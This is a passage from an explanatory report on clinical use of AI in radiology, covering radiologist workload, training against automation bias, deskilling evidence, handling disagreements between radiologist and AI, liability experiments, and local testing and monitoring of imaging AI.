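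Radiologists may not be able to spend the time AI saves on checking its output, because they are likely to have more imaging to read. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* notes a shortage of radiologists in most areas and uses a task-based model to predict how AI will change demand for them over five years. In the model, growth in imaging probably offsets the productivity gains, so the need for radiologists keeps rising, though more slowly. Detection and triage products barely reduce the workload, while report drafting reduces it more.

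A randomized trial of 911 people who had low-dose chest CT at a health checkup supports the prediction for detection software. Radiologists detected more nodules with AI than without it, but their reading time did not differ significantly, ReachMD reports. According to AuntMinnie, all ten readers were chest specialists, and reading time was the trial's main outcome. On these figures, the software gave a department more nodules to follow up without saving reading time.

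In the study of routine chest X-rays described in the previous section, drafted reports cut the median reporting time from 120 to 32 seconds. Radiologists could spend another 30 seconds searching each image and still save nearly half the original time. But if managers fill all the saved time with more X-rays, radiologists have to spot the draft's omissions at almost four times their former pace. There is little evidence on which happens in practice. A hospital should therefore decide how to use the saved time before it buys the software, and afterwards track how many scans each radiologist reports per hour.

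### Training readers on the software's mistakes

A useful course would show readers where the local product fails, have them practice on wrong outputs, and later give them feedback on cases where they overruled it. Pesapane wants residents to write one line whenever they and the AI disagree, so that after a year they have a record of its failures on their own patients. He also wants them to notice when they are reading faster, and to practice disagreeing with the AI aloud in meetings with other specialists. His proposed syllabus for residents explicitly leaves out how neural networks work.

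Hodder, a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, suggests that hospitals build teaching libraries from scans that their AI misread. In one of her examples, residents review head scans that the AI flagged for bleeding, decide whether they agree and explain why. This would teach them to reject false alarms. The library would also need scans with bleeding that the AI missed, which are harder to collect because nothing marks them.

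Readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* received training that the vendor designed to resemble what it would provide in practice. They watched a 10-minute video and reviewed 100 mammograms labeled with the AI's decision and whether and where the woman had cancer. Seeing the correct answer beside the AI's is useful, but 100 cases may contain few AI mistakes. If half showed cancer and the AI marked 90 percent of those, a reader would see only five missed cancers. The cases also came from a screening center outside the study, so readers could not learn from them how the software fails on local equipment.

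Readers learn even more slowly from experience on the job. The 22 readers in that study read an average of 6,000 mammograms a year. At about 6 detectable cancers per 1,000, each reader would see about 36 cancers a year, and an AI with 90 percent sensitivity would miss about four of them. A reader who also overlooked two of those four might not find out until the women came back with symptoms. Feedback on overrides therefore has to include later diagnoses, and departments will learn more by pooling their readers' cases.

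No published radiology trial seems to have tested whether a training course makes readers less likely to accept wrong advice from AI. The closest study is *Upskilling or deskilling*, in which eight residents scored the severity of disease on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the display. AI support reduced their scoring errors and raised agreement between them by 22 percent, and they resisted the AI's errors once these exceeded a certain size. This suggests that residents can recognize gross mistakes, though it doesn't show that they learned to do so through training. Small mistakes are the most likely to go unnoticed.

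A proper trial would randomly assign readers to a course or to no course, test both groups on scans with correct and incorrect AI outputs, and ideally repeat the test some months later. It would also need to count how often readers rejected correct outputs, because a course full of examples of AI failures could just make them distrust the software. Readers need the knowledge, so training is worth providing, but until someone runs such a trial, a hospital shouldn't count on training to offset a heavier workload.

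### Hidden test cases

Giving readers cases with known answers is another way to find out whether they are still checking. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using a method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, or displays a bag that doesn't exist. After the screener responds, the software displays a message that it was a test. The airport can measure how many of these threats each screener catches, and screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them.

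A radiology department could put old scans with confirmed diagnoses into the reading list under invented names. To measure automation bias, it would choose scans on which its own software had missed the disease or marked something harmless. Adding an artificial tumor to a real patient's scan would be too dangerous, because if no one removed it, the patient could be treated for a disease they don't have.

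Even a complete old scan used as a test needs a believable record for the invented patient, because radiologists check earlier images and medical notes. The system must reveal that the case is a test before anyone phones the emergency department about a bleed or sends a bill. The hospital also needs a lawful basis for reusing patients' scans, and it should tell staff that the program exists without identifying the test cases in advance.

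The most serious objection to test cases is that they delay real patients. In the earlier queue example with 5 scans arriving an hour, adding one test for every 50 real scans raises the mean time to a completed reading from 60 to about 67 minutes. On a quiet shift with 3 arrivals an hour, the same share of tests adds less than half a minute. Tests therefore delay patients least when the department is quiet, but running them only then would miss the busy hours, when readers are most likely to take shortcuts.

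The results would also give only a rough estimate of each radiologist's performance. A radiologist who catches 16 of 20 test cases in a year could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, which is too wide a range to justify ranking or disciplining individuals. Testing twelve radiologists on 20 cases each would give the department's average to within about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to judge whether the department's checking works.

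Tests outside the reading list avoid most of these problems. In Britain, everyone who reads mammograms for the national screening program has to complete PERFORMS. Each test has 60 examinations, and readers receive individual feedback and a comparison with all other readers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*. It would be easy to give every reader a similar test that includes some wrong AI outputs, although people who know they are being tested may search more carefully than they do in routine work. Such a test is still the better first step for most hospitals, because nobody appears to have shown that hidden tests in a live reading list reduce missed disease.

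### Whether reading with AI erodes skill

A radiologist can catch the AI's mistakes only if they can still find disease without its help. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, at four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to point out polyps (summarized in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

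The fall of 6 percentage points was unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational and something other than lost skill could explain it. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate. Workload is a more plausible explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

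eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports a detection rate of 25.3 percent with the AI switched on. That is lower than the doctors' rate before they had any AI, although AI raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 percent in 44 randomized trials that Zhou cites. Either the doctors lost enough skill to cancel the software's help or, as seems more likely, something else at the centers reduced detection both with and without AI.

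A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and found no lasting loss of skill. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
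| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced, so they had neither lost skill nor learned much from the software. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, so any effect may be temporary. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm, and it can't rule out a modest loss of skill, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp.

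Evidence from colonoscopy applies only indirectly to radiology. The doctor has to steer the camera and clean and unfold the bowel wall, so a careless doctor may never bring a polyp into view. A radiologist receives a complete set of images and can review them again. But both tasks involve searching for small abnormalities while software points some of them out, so a similar effect is plausible.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, studied three senior radiologists who had reported 980 chest CTs before their hospital introduced AI. After using AI for about 26 months, the radiologists stopped and reread the same scans without it, then did so again three months later. They reported a nodule on 37.8 percent of the scans originally, 26.5 percent just after they stopped using AI, and 43.2 percent three months later. Most of the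 change involved nodules of 5 mm or less.

This pattern fits a temporary loss of attention to small nodules, but the three readings differed in other ways. The first took place during ordinary clinical work, whereas the rereadings used only the images. By the last reading, the radiologists had already seen every scan twice, which may explain why they reported more nodules than they had at the start. The study also had no comparison group that had never used AI. Since nobody established which nodules were real, Wu and colleagues can't say whether the radiologists missed disease or reported fewer harmless specks. They do identify a practical risk that readers may be least prepared to work alone just after the software fails. A hospital could give radiologists fewer scans per hour during an outage.

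### Should residents read without AI first?

Experienced radiologists learned to read images before AI arrived, but new residents may not get to learn without it. Radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* worried that residents with constant AI support would fail to develop diagnostic intuition, although they mostly described skill loss as a future problem. No study seems to have trained one group of residents with AI and another without it, then compared how well they read alone. According to *Radiology AI training and assessment*, it is still an open question whether residents should have AI from the beginning.

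Pesapane recommends that residents form their own reading before opening the AI output, which he calls the least demanding protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. Reading first did little to protect the radiologists in his own experiment, but that experiment measured only errors on the day. Residents who commit to an answer first can also compare it with the AI's and their supervisor's, and they practice searching a whole image every time.

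One objection to restricting residents' use of AI is that they need the help most. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, AI raised senior residents' sensitivity from 55.4 to 64.1 percent, while the consultants' gain of 2 points could have been due to chance. Withholding AI completely could therefore leave some patients undiagnosed, unless a supervisor catches what the resident misses. Showing the AI output after the resident's first reading keeps most of that benefit but takes longer, and a resident on a busy night shift may rush the first reading to reach the output. Residents will also spend their careers working with AI, so they need practice in using it.

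These objections are much stronger against banning AI from training than against delaying it by a few minutes. It would be reasonable to have residents record a short conclusion before they see the AI output, except in emergencies when the delay could harm the patient. Supervisors could then test residents regularly without AI to see whether their own reading was improving. If a resident's results improved only with the software on, the supervisor could give them more unaided practice before they worked nights alone.

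## When radiologist and AI disagree

Radiologists who write down a conclusion before opening the AI output will sometimes find that the AI disagrees. Someone then has to decide which is right, perhaps while the patient is waiting to go home. Radiologists also disagree with each other. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* examined a program in which two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and found that one of the two had called the mammogram negative in 23 percent of the cancers that screening detected. Such programs use arbitration, in which a further reader or a panel settles the case, so most of the evidence on disagreements comes from breast screening.

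### How often each side proves right

Robinson and Johnston reviewed two years of disagreements between human readers at one unit in Northern Ireland (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024). Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues added AI to double reading for 15,356 women in Germany (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026). A consensus conference discussed every mammogram that either radiologist found suspicious or that received the AI's highest score. The table also includes two kinds of disagreement from the PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues.

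| Disagreement | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers | Cancers per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers disagreed (Robinson and Johnston) | 815 | 312 | 40 | 1 in 20 |
| Only the AI was suspicious (Lehnen and colleagues) | 861 | 149 | 10 | 1 in 86 |
| AI highly suspicious, radiologist called it normal (PRAIM) | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 1 in 11 |
| AI tagged it normal, case still went to consensus (PRAIM) | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 1 in 402 |

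The second and third rows differ partly because the programs used different thresholds for flagging mammograms. Lehnen's software gave its highest score to 8 percent of mammograms, while PRAIM's issued alerts for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. Two radiologists had also cleared each of Lehnen's 861 cases, whereas a PRAIM alert appeared after one radiologist called the mammogram normal. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own disputed flags will be right as often as those in either program.

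A panel that always sides with the AI when the AI finds nothing could miss some of the most dangerous cancers, even though the last row might make this approach look safe. The AI in Lehnen's study missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. By contrast, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found had features of slower-growing disease.

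There can be far too many disagreements for a panel to review. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* compared AI with radiologists on 93,319 X-rays from county and township clinics in China. According to its totals, the AI alone flagged 12,877 X-rays, and 159 of those patients, or one in 81, had tuberculosis that the radiologists had missed. The radiologists alone flagged another 41, and none of those patients had tuberculosis. A panel reviewing every disagreement would have had to read about one X-ray in seven.

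### When a panel overrules a correct flag

The most detailed test of arbitration is *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which used old mammograms from 45,602 British women. Pairs of readers settled 8,732 cases, some from ordinary double reading and some from double reading with Google's AI as the second reader. Using AI raised the share of women needing arbitration from 3.9 to 9.4 percent at a center that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 11.3 to 13.8 percent at a center that arbitrates every proposed recall.

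The pairs rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, but they also dismissed its correct flags for 93 women with cancer. They were wrong about once in every 26 times they overruled an AI recall, which is a low error rate. However, 80 of the 93 women had cancers that were found only later, between screenings or at the next round, and AI could offer the greatest benefit by catching such cancers early. Judging by the study's percentages, the AI flagged about 105 of these cancers, so the pairs dismissed about three in four. After arbitration, using AI did not lead to earlier detection than using two human readers.

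Some of these dismissals may have been reasonable. The investigators knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 of them, and both the cancer and at least one wrong place in another 20. In 36 women it had marked only the wrong place, so the pair may have been right to reject the mark even though the woman had cancer. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked only one. Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. Readers may have dismissed a suspicious area because it hadn't changed since the earlier mammogram.

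Consensus panels may also trust colleagues more than software. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that panels in the ScreenTrustCAD study discussed 5,480 of 54,991 women and recalled 1,348. They recalled 57.2 percent of women flagged by two radiologists but not the AI, and 38.6 percent of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI. Yet only 2.5 percent of the women recalled after two radiologists flagged them had cancer, compared with 25 percent of those recalled after one radiologist and the AI did, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

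That works out at about 9 cancers among the 629 women discussed in the first group and 61 among the 632 in the second. The panel recalled fewer women in the second group but found nearly seven times as many cancers there, so its greater reluctance to recall them can't explain the difference. The panel seems to have given a second radiologist's opinion too much weight, or the AI's too little.

Arbitrators make mistakes without AI too. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, they recalled 91.2 percent of the women with cancer whose cases they reviewed and cleared 52.5 percent of those without cancer. Women whose mammograms a panel had discussed and dismissed had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both readers had cleared. Programs should therefore follow up dismissed cases separately.

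### A procedure for a single case

A screening panel can meet days after the mammogram to resolve a disagreement, but an emergency department may have only minutes. There seem to be no trials of an escalation procedure for emergency scans, so what follows is a proposal based on the evidence from screening.

The radiologist searches the scan and records a conclusion before seeing the AI output. The system saves the conclusion with the time, then shows the AI output and saves it with the software version. If the conclusion and the output conflict, the radiologist looks at the scan again. If the radiologist still disagrees with the AI, the next step depends on how much harm an error by the radiologist could cause.

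| Possible harm | Example | Who settles it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Brain bleed, torn aorta | Second radiologist on call | 30 minutes |
| Within weeks or months | Suspected lung tumor | Specialist in that part of the body | Two working days |
| Little or none | Tiny, probably harmless nodule | The first radiologist's decision stands | None |

A hospital would have to adjust these limits to its staffing. The last row matters because most disagreements would not change the report, as in the lung nodule study described earlier.

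The second radiologist should look at the scan before learning what the first radiologist or the AI concluded. Otherwise they may favor their colleague, as the Stockholm panel apparently did. They should then see both opinions, each labelled with its source, because Sossavi's readers corrected more errors when they knew which opinion came from the AI.

Each time limit also needs a default for cases still unresolved when it expires. For a patient about to go home, the default should usually be to keep them in the hospital. Choosing a default is harder for a stroke patient awaiting a clot-dissolving drug, because the drug can worsen a bleed but more brain tissue can die during a delay. The stroke specialist should join that discussion immediately.

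### A possible bleed at two in the morning

Suppose a 68-year-old man falls down the stairs and has a head CT at 1:40 a.m. He takes a blood thinner, and the emergency doctor plans to send him home at 2:30. At 1:52 the radiologist records "no bleeding". The AI output then appears, with a box around a thin bright line on the membrane between the two halves of the brain. The radiologist looks again and thinks the line is a harmless calcium deposit.

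In the first section's example, the AI flagged 925 of 10,000 head CTs, and 450 of the flags were right. If radiologists wrongly rejected one in ten of the correct flags and rightly rejected 95 percent of the false ones, they would reject 45 correct flags and about 451 false ones, so 9 percent of the rejected flags would be real bleeds. If they wrongly rejected three in ten of the correct flags, which may be more realistic for small bleeds, the figure would be 23 percent. Either figure is too high to send this man home without another opinion.

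At 1:56 the radiologist phones the emergency doctor and asks her to keep the patient and withhold his blood thinner. She repeats the message back. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, calls for faster, direct communication when a finding may need urgent treatment. It recommends a phone call or an in-person conversation, or an electronic message if the system documents receipt. The radiologist should document the communication, for example its date, time, method and the recipient's name. The document is guidance, not a legal standard, and sets no limit in minutes.

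A second radiologist opens the scan from home at 2:15 and, before seeing the other opinions, writes "possible thin bleed". The two radiologists talk but can't agree within the 30-minute limit, so the man stays under observation, with another CT planned for 8:00. The report describes the line as probably calcium but possibly a small bleed. At 7:30 an old CT arrives from another hospital and shows the same line. The doctor cancels the repeat scan and sends the man home, and the radiologist records the AI flag as false.

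The man spent an unnecessary night in hospital. At 9 percent, that would happen to about ten patients for every bleed the procedure caught. About one head CT in 20 would have a disputed flag, so a hospital doing 20 a night would call its second radiologist about once a night. A small hospital would probably need to share that radiologist with other hospitals.

### When the AI finds something after the report is signed

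AI output can arrive late because a server stalled or because the hospital uses AI to double-check signed reports. For example, a radiologist might report a chest CT as normal at 9:20, and the AI might mark a possible clot in a lung artery at 10:05, after the patient has gone home.

A radiologist on duty should check the images first, because the AI's mark could be false. If there is a clot, the radiologist should phone the doctor now responsible for the patient. The doctor who ordered the scan may have gone off shift, so the hospital should decide in advance who takes these calls. The American College of Radiology says that discrepancies found after the final report may need urgent communication. If the radiologist can't reach the doctor quickly, it may be appropriate to tell the patient directly.

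The radiologist then adds a dated amendment, called an addendum, and leaves the original text in place because other doctors may have acted on it. The College recommends archiving preliminary reports for the same reason. The addendum could read: "Addendum, 10:25. Review after an AI alert shows a clot in the right lower lung artery, not described in the original report. Dr. Shah informed by phone at 10:15 and confirmed receipt."

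Someone should phone the patient and tell him that the scan shows a clot, that the first report did not mention it, and that he needs to return immediately. The College recommends making all imaging reports readily available to patients, so without a call he could learn about the clot from an online portal. The caller shouldn't guess whether the first radiologist was careless, because some lesions can't be identified without AI, as in the spinal lesion study described earlier. But if a review later finds an avoidable error, the hospital should tell the patient.

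If the radiologist decides the late mark is false, the report needs no amendment. The hospital should still record the decision and who made it.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overruled the AI

Radiologists also have to consider how a disagreement would look in court. Researchers at Brown University asked 1,334 members of the public to judge a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient or family, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

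| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the disease, an effect that lead author Michael Bernstein calls an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong removed the penalty for the brain bleed but not for lung cancer. That error rate among flags is close to the one in this report's head CT example.

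A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of reading matters. Its 282 participants considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding (AJMC, 2026). Nearly 75 percent found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

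Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, although the ratio of these figures is about 1.4. If half the participants read each version, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability. Reading twice is less certain to prevent errors, given the results of Pesapane's experiment.

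These experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, and in many countries a judge decides instead. The results are better evidence of how AI changes people's reactions than of how often radiologists would lose in court.

### The incentive to agree, and what to keep on record

The AI penalty gives radiologists a reason to follow flags they doubt. If they wrongly overrule the AI, the patient's lawyer can point to its correct output. Wrongly agreeing usually leads to an unnecessary scan or a night in hospital, which mainly burdens the patient and is less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

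Keeping the AI output could strengthen radiologists' incentive to agree with it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with and without simulated AI results, which included eight false alarms. They excluded one radiologist from the analysis for doubting the cover story. On the eight X-rays with false alarms, the other five recommended an unnecessary CT in 51.4 percent of readings without AI, 80.5 percent with AI when told the hospital would delete its output, and 86.0 percent when told the hospital would keep it. The difference between deleting and keeping was only about two of 40 readings, much smaller than the effect of seeing the false alarm, and nobody faced a real lawsuit.

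There are other arguments against storing every overruled output in the patient's record. A doctor might mistake an old false alarm for a confirmed finding, and a lawyer could cite the one flag that proved right without mentioning the hundreds that were wrong. A draft of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* advised against permanently storing AI output unless a qualified physician had incorporated it into the usual reporting process. The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* reports that the College's council approved the document at its 2026 meeting, though the final wording may differ from the draft.

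A hospital that deletes overruled AI outputs can't learn which ones were right. The British arbitration study could identify the 93 wrongly dismissed cancers only because it had both the AI's marks and years of follow-up. Records can also show which flags aren't worth arbitrating. Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among top-scoring mammograms where the AI had marked only calcium deposits and scored the deposits below 75 out of 100. A saved first opinion could also help a radiologist show that they had searched the scan before seeing the AI output, which made a large difference to the mock jurors.

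The best compromise is to keep two records. A quality log would contain every disagreement, with the first opinion, the AI output, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis. The patient's record would contain only disagreements that went to arbitration or affected care. As the draft recommends, the log should also include cases where the radiologist accepted the AI's output, so that it documents mistakes from agreeing with the AI as clearly as mistakes from overruling it.

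Depending on local law, a court might still order the hospital to hand over the log, so the hospital should get legal advice before starting it. The hospital should also keep a dated record of how often the AI's flags and negative results are wrong. Jurors who see that the AI flagged a bleed could then learn how many of its other flags were false.

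## Testing an AI system locally and watching it in use

To know how often its AI is wrong, a hospital has to test the software on its own patients and keep counting errors afterwards. The vendor's figures are a poor substitute. In Fornell's *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, Christoph Wald, one of the College's leaders, says that AI doesn't necessarily work in a practice as it did in pre-market testing.

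The table follows a brain-bleed detector through testing and use in one hospital. The stopping rules are proposals, since no study seems to have tested such a set together. Each hospital would have to adjust the numbers.

| Step | What the hospital measures | Result that stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of product | Published accuracy on the hospital's scanner models and patient groups | No data for a scanner in use |
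| Test on stored scans | Sensitivity and specificity, separately for each scanner | Sensitivity below the minimum agreed beforehand |
| Silent mode | Share of scans with a result, delay, share flagged | Any result on the wrong patient, or twice the expected flags |
| Limited start | Overrides, reading time, complaints | A ward treats a patient on an alert no radiologist has checked |
| Routine use | Monthly flags, bleeds discovered later | Flags outside the expected range, or repeated similar misses |
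| Software update | Old and new versions on the same scans | The new version misses important bleeds that the old one found |
| Withdrawal | Who still relies on the alerts, and what data the vendor holds | Staff who don't yet know that the alerts will end |

### Choosing a product and testing it on stored scans

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises each practice to set up a governance group that oversees its AI from selection to withdrawal. At least one member should be a physician who can interpret the images without the software. The colleague who requests a product should not be a member. The group should agree on the minimum acceptable performance before the test, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a lower figure after seeing the result.

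A radiology department can rule out a product early if it doesn't work well on the department's scanners. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three models of machine. With the same threshold everywhere, the AI flagged 23.5 percent of mammograms from the Siemens machine but only 5.0 percent from the Philips machine. It caught 90.5 percent of the cancers on the Siemens machine and 65.7 percent on the Philips. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine raised its detection rate only to 77.1 percent, so Blum and colleagues suggest that programs may have to stop using AI on some devices. Only 35 women screened on the Philips machine had cancer, so the AI's sensitivity on that machine is uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference in how often it flagged mammograms.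 A company executive told the investigators that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

If the product passes this stage, the hospital runs it on stored scans with known diagnoses. The number of positive cases it needs depends on the sensitivity it expects, *p*, and the margin of error it will accept, *d*:

positive cases = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. For a sensitivity near 90 percent and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or 139 positive cases after rounding up. To collect them, the hospital needs about 2,800 consecutive scans if 5 percent show the disease, or 27,800 if 0.5 percent do.

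Searching old reports for bleeds is quicker than working through consecutive scans, but it finds only the bleeds that radiologists noticed. The hospital should add some that radiologists missed and a later scan or surgery revealed. To estimate a specificity near 95 percent within 2 percentage points, it also needs about 460 scans without a bleed. For separate estimates on three scanners, it needs that many from each.

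Published tests often fall short of these numbers. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software* cites studies that measured one product's sensitivity for lung clots at 82.5, 90.7 and 95.5 percent at different hospitals. The lowest figure comes from 3,003 CTs, of which about 40 (1.3 percent) showed a clot. With so few positive scans, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 67 to 93 percent. The highest figure comes from about 68 patients and has a range of about 88 to 99 percent. The product may perform differently at the two hospitals, but part of the gap could be chance.

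### Silent mode and faults between systems

In silent mode, the AI runs on live scans but the hospital hides its output from everyone treating the patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows why this step is worth the delay. Google's mammography AI had already done well on stored mammograms from 115,973 British women. The investigators then ran it silently at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services.

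For a trial in 2023, investigators set the AI's threshold using mammograms from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. Resetting the threshold lowered the AI's rates to 6.7 and 10.0 percent. No woman was recalled unnecessarily because of the first setting. A hospital should therefore test the software on recent stored scans, and still expect that it may perform unexpectedly in live use.

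The recall rate revealed this problem quickly because every mammogram contributes to it. Sensitivity takes far longer to measure because it depends only on the women who have cancer. The whole silent trial included 9,266 women, and screening detected cancer in 73 of them. A service in South Birmingham ran a different AI silently for eight months, during which human readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*. With 78 cancers, a sensitivity estimate near 90 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

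Running an AI system on live scans also exposes faults in the connections between systems. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fetches scans from a hospital's archive, sends them to AI models and returns the results to the viewer. At the Montreal Heart Institute, it created 607 jobs in about six weeks for models that analyse X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. Ninety-two of the jobs (15.2 percent) failed, all because the imaging study contained no series (set of images) of the type the model needed. Rejecting those studies was correct, and the platform displays the reason whenever a model doesn't run.

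Some faults persist after silent mode. Of the 140 negative ratings the Montreal clinicians gave AI results, 19 concerned the wrong series or the wrong side of the body and 14 concerned slow results. The platform's developers also audited each model's files before displaying it, and found one whose label named the wrong type of scan and others with missing components.

A hospital can catch missing output by checking each day's results against the list of scans the AI should have analysed. Every scan should have a result, a rejection with a reason, or an error message. To check for mix-ups between patients, staff can send test scans under invented names through the whole system and confirm that the name, scan number and side of the body still match at the end. They should repeat this test after any change to the archive or network. One mismatch is enough to stop the rollout, since the same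 fault could affect every later scan.

After silent mode, the hospital starts using the system on a limited scale, perhaps with one scanner and a few radiologists during the day. It can now measure how people respond to the system, which it couldn't do in silent mode. If radiologists dismiss nearly every flag, or if their reading time rises sharply, the governance group should find out why before it adds the night shift.

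### Comparing AI output with signed reports

Monitoring has to continue once everyone uses the software. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says developers should track drift and hospitals should check that the workflow is safe, but warns that separate data stores may limit monitoring across organizations. A vendor may never learn which patients turned out to have a bleed, so the hospital also has to check the software's accuracy.

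The usual way to check an AI system locally is to compare its output with radiologists' reports. Many of the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* did this by hand, mostly for an initial evaluation. Ten did no ongoing monitoring, largely because their projects were still at an early stage. Language models can now extract the diagnosis from each report, so thousands of cases can be compared.

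However, the comparison can't detect a bleed that both the AI and the radiologist missed. In the first section's example, 500 patients have a bleed and the AI flags 450. Suppose the reports also mention 450. If the radiologists' misses are unrelated to the AI's, the AI flags 405 of the 450 reported bleeds, and the comparison gives the correct sensitivity of 90 percent. If the AI and the radiologists miss the same 50 faint bleeds, the AI flags every reported bleed, and its sensitivity appears to be 100 percent.

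Automation bias makes this worse because the radiologists' reports depend partly on the AI. Suppose radiologists who see the output report 98 percent of the bleeds it flags and 60 percent of those it doesn't. If the AI's true sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, its sensitivity measured against the reports falls from about 94 to 87 percent. The software looks better than it is both before and after the decline, and the decline looks smaller than it is.

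*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much an AI's apparent value can depend on the reference labels. The researchers asked 51 high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without AI, in two sessions 28 days apart. Measured against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 percent without AI to 65.3 percent with it. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then graded the same X-rays and classed 23 as indeterminate. Measured against the panel's grades for the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, a gain that could be due to chance.

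The students had gained most on the 23 X-rays that the panel couldn't classify. The developers had trained the AI on labels from the same database, so it steered students towards that database's answers on the images where the right answer was in doubt. The panel isn't a perfect reference either, because its members often disagreed. The experiment also didn't test labels that people had written with AI assistance. A hospital that scores its AI against reports written with the AI's output on the screen has a more direct form of the problem, but nobody seems to have measured how much it distorts the results.

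The hospital can reduce the distortion with evidence that doesn't come from the first report. It can check whether patients with a negative CT had a bleed on a later scan, at surgery or on readmission. A radiologist can also reread a random sample without the AI output. The hospital can also use reports from the silent period, since the AI couldn't have influenced them. If the AI reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, there are no radiologists' reports to compare with its own, so *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of those X-rays.

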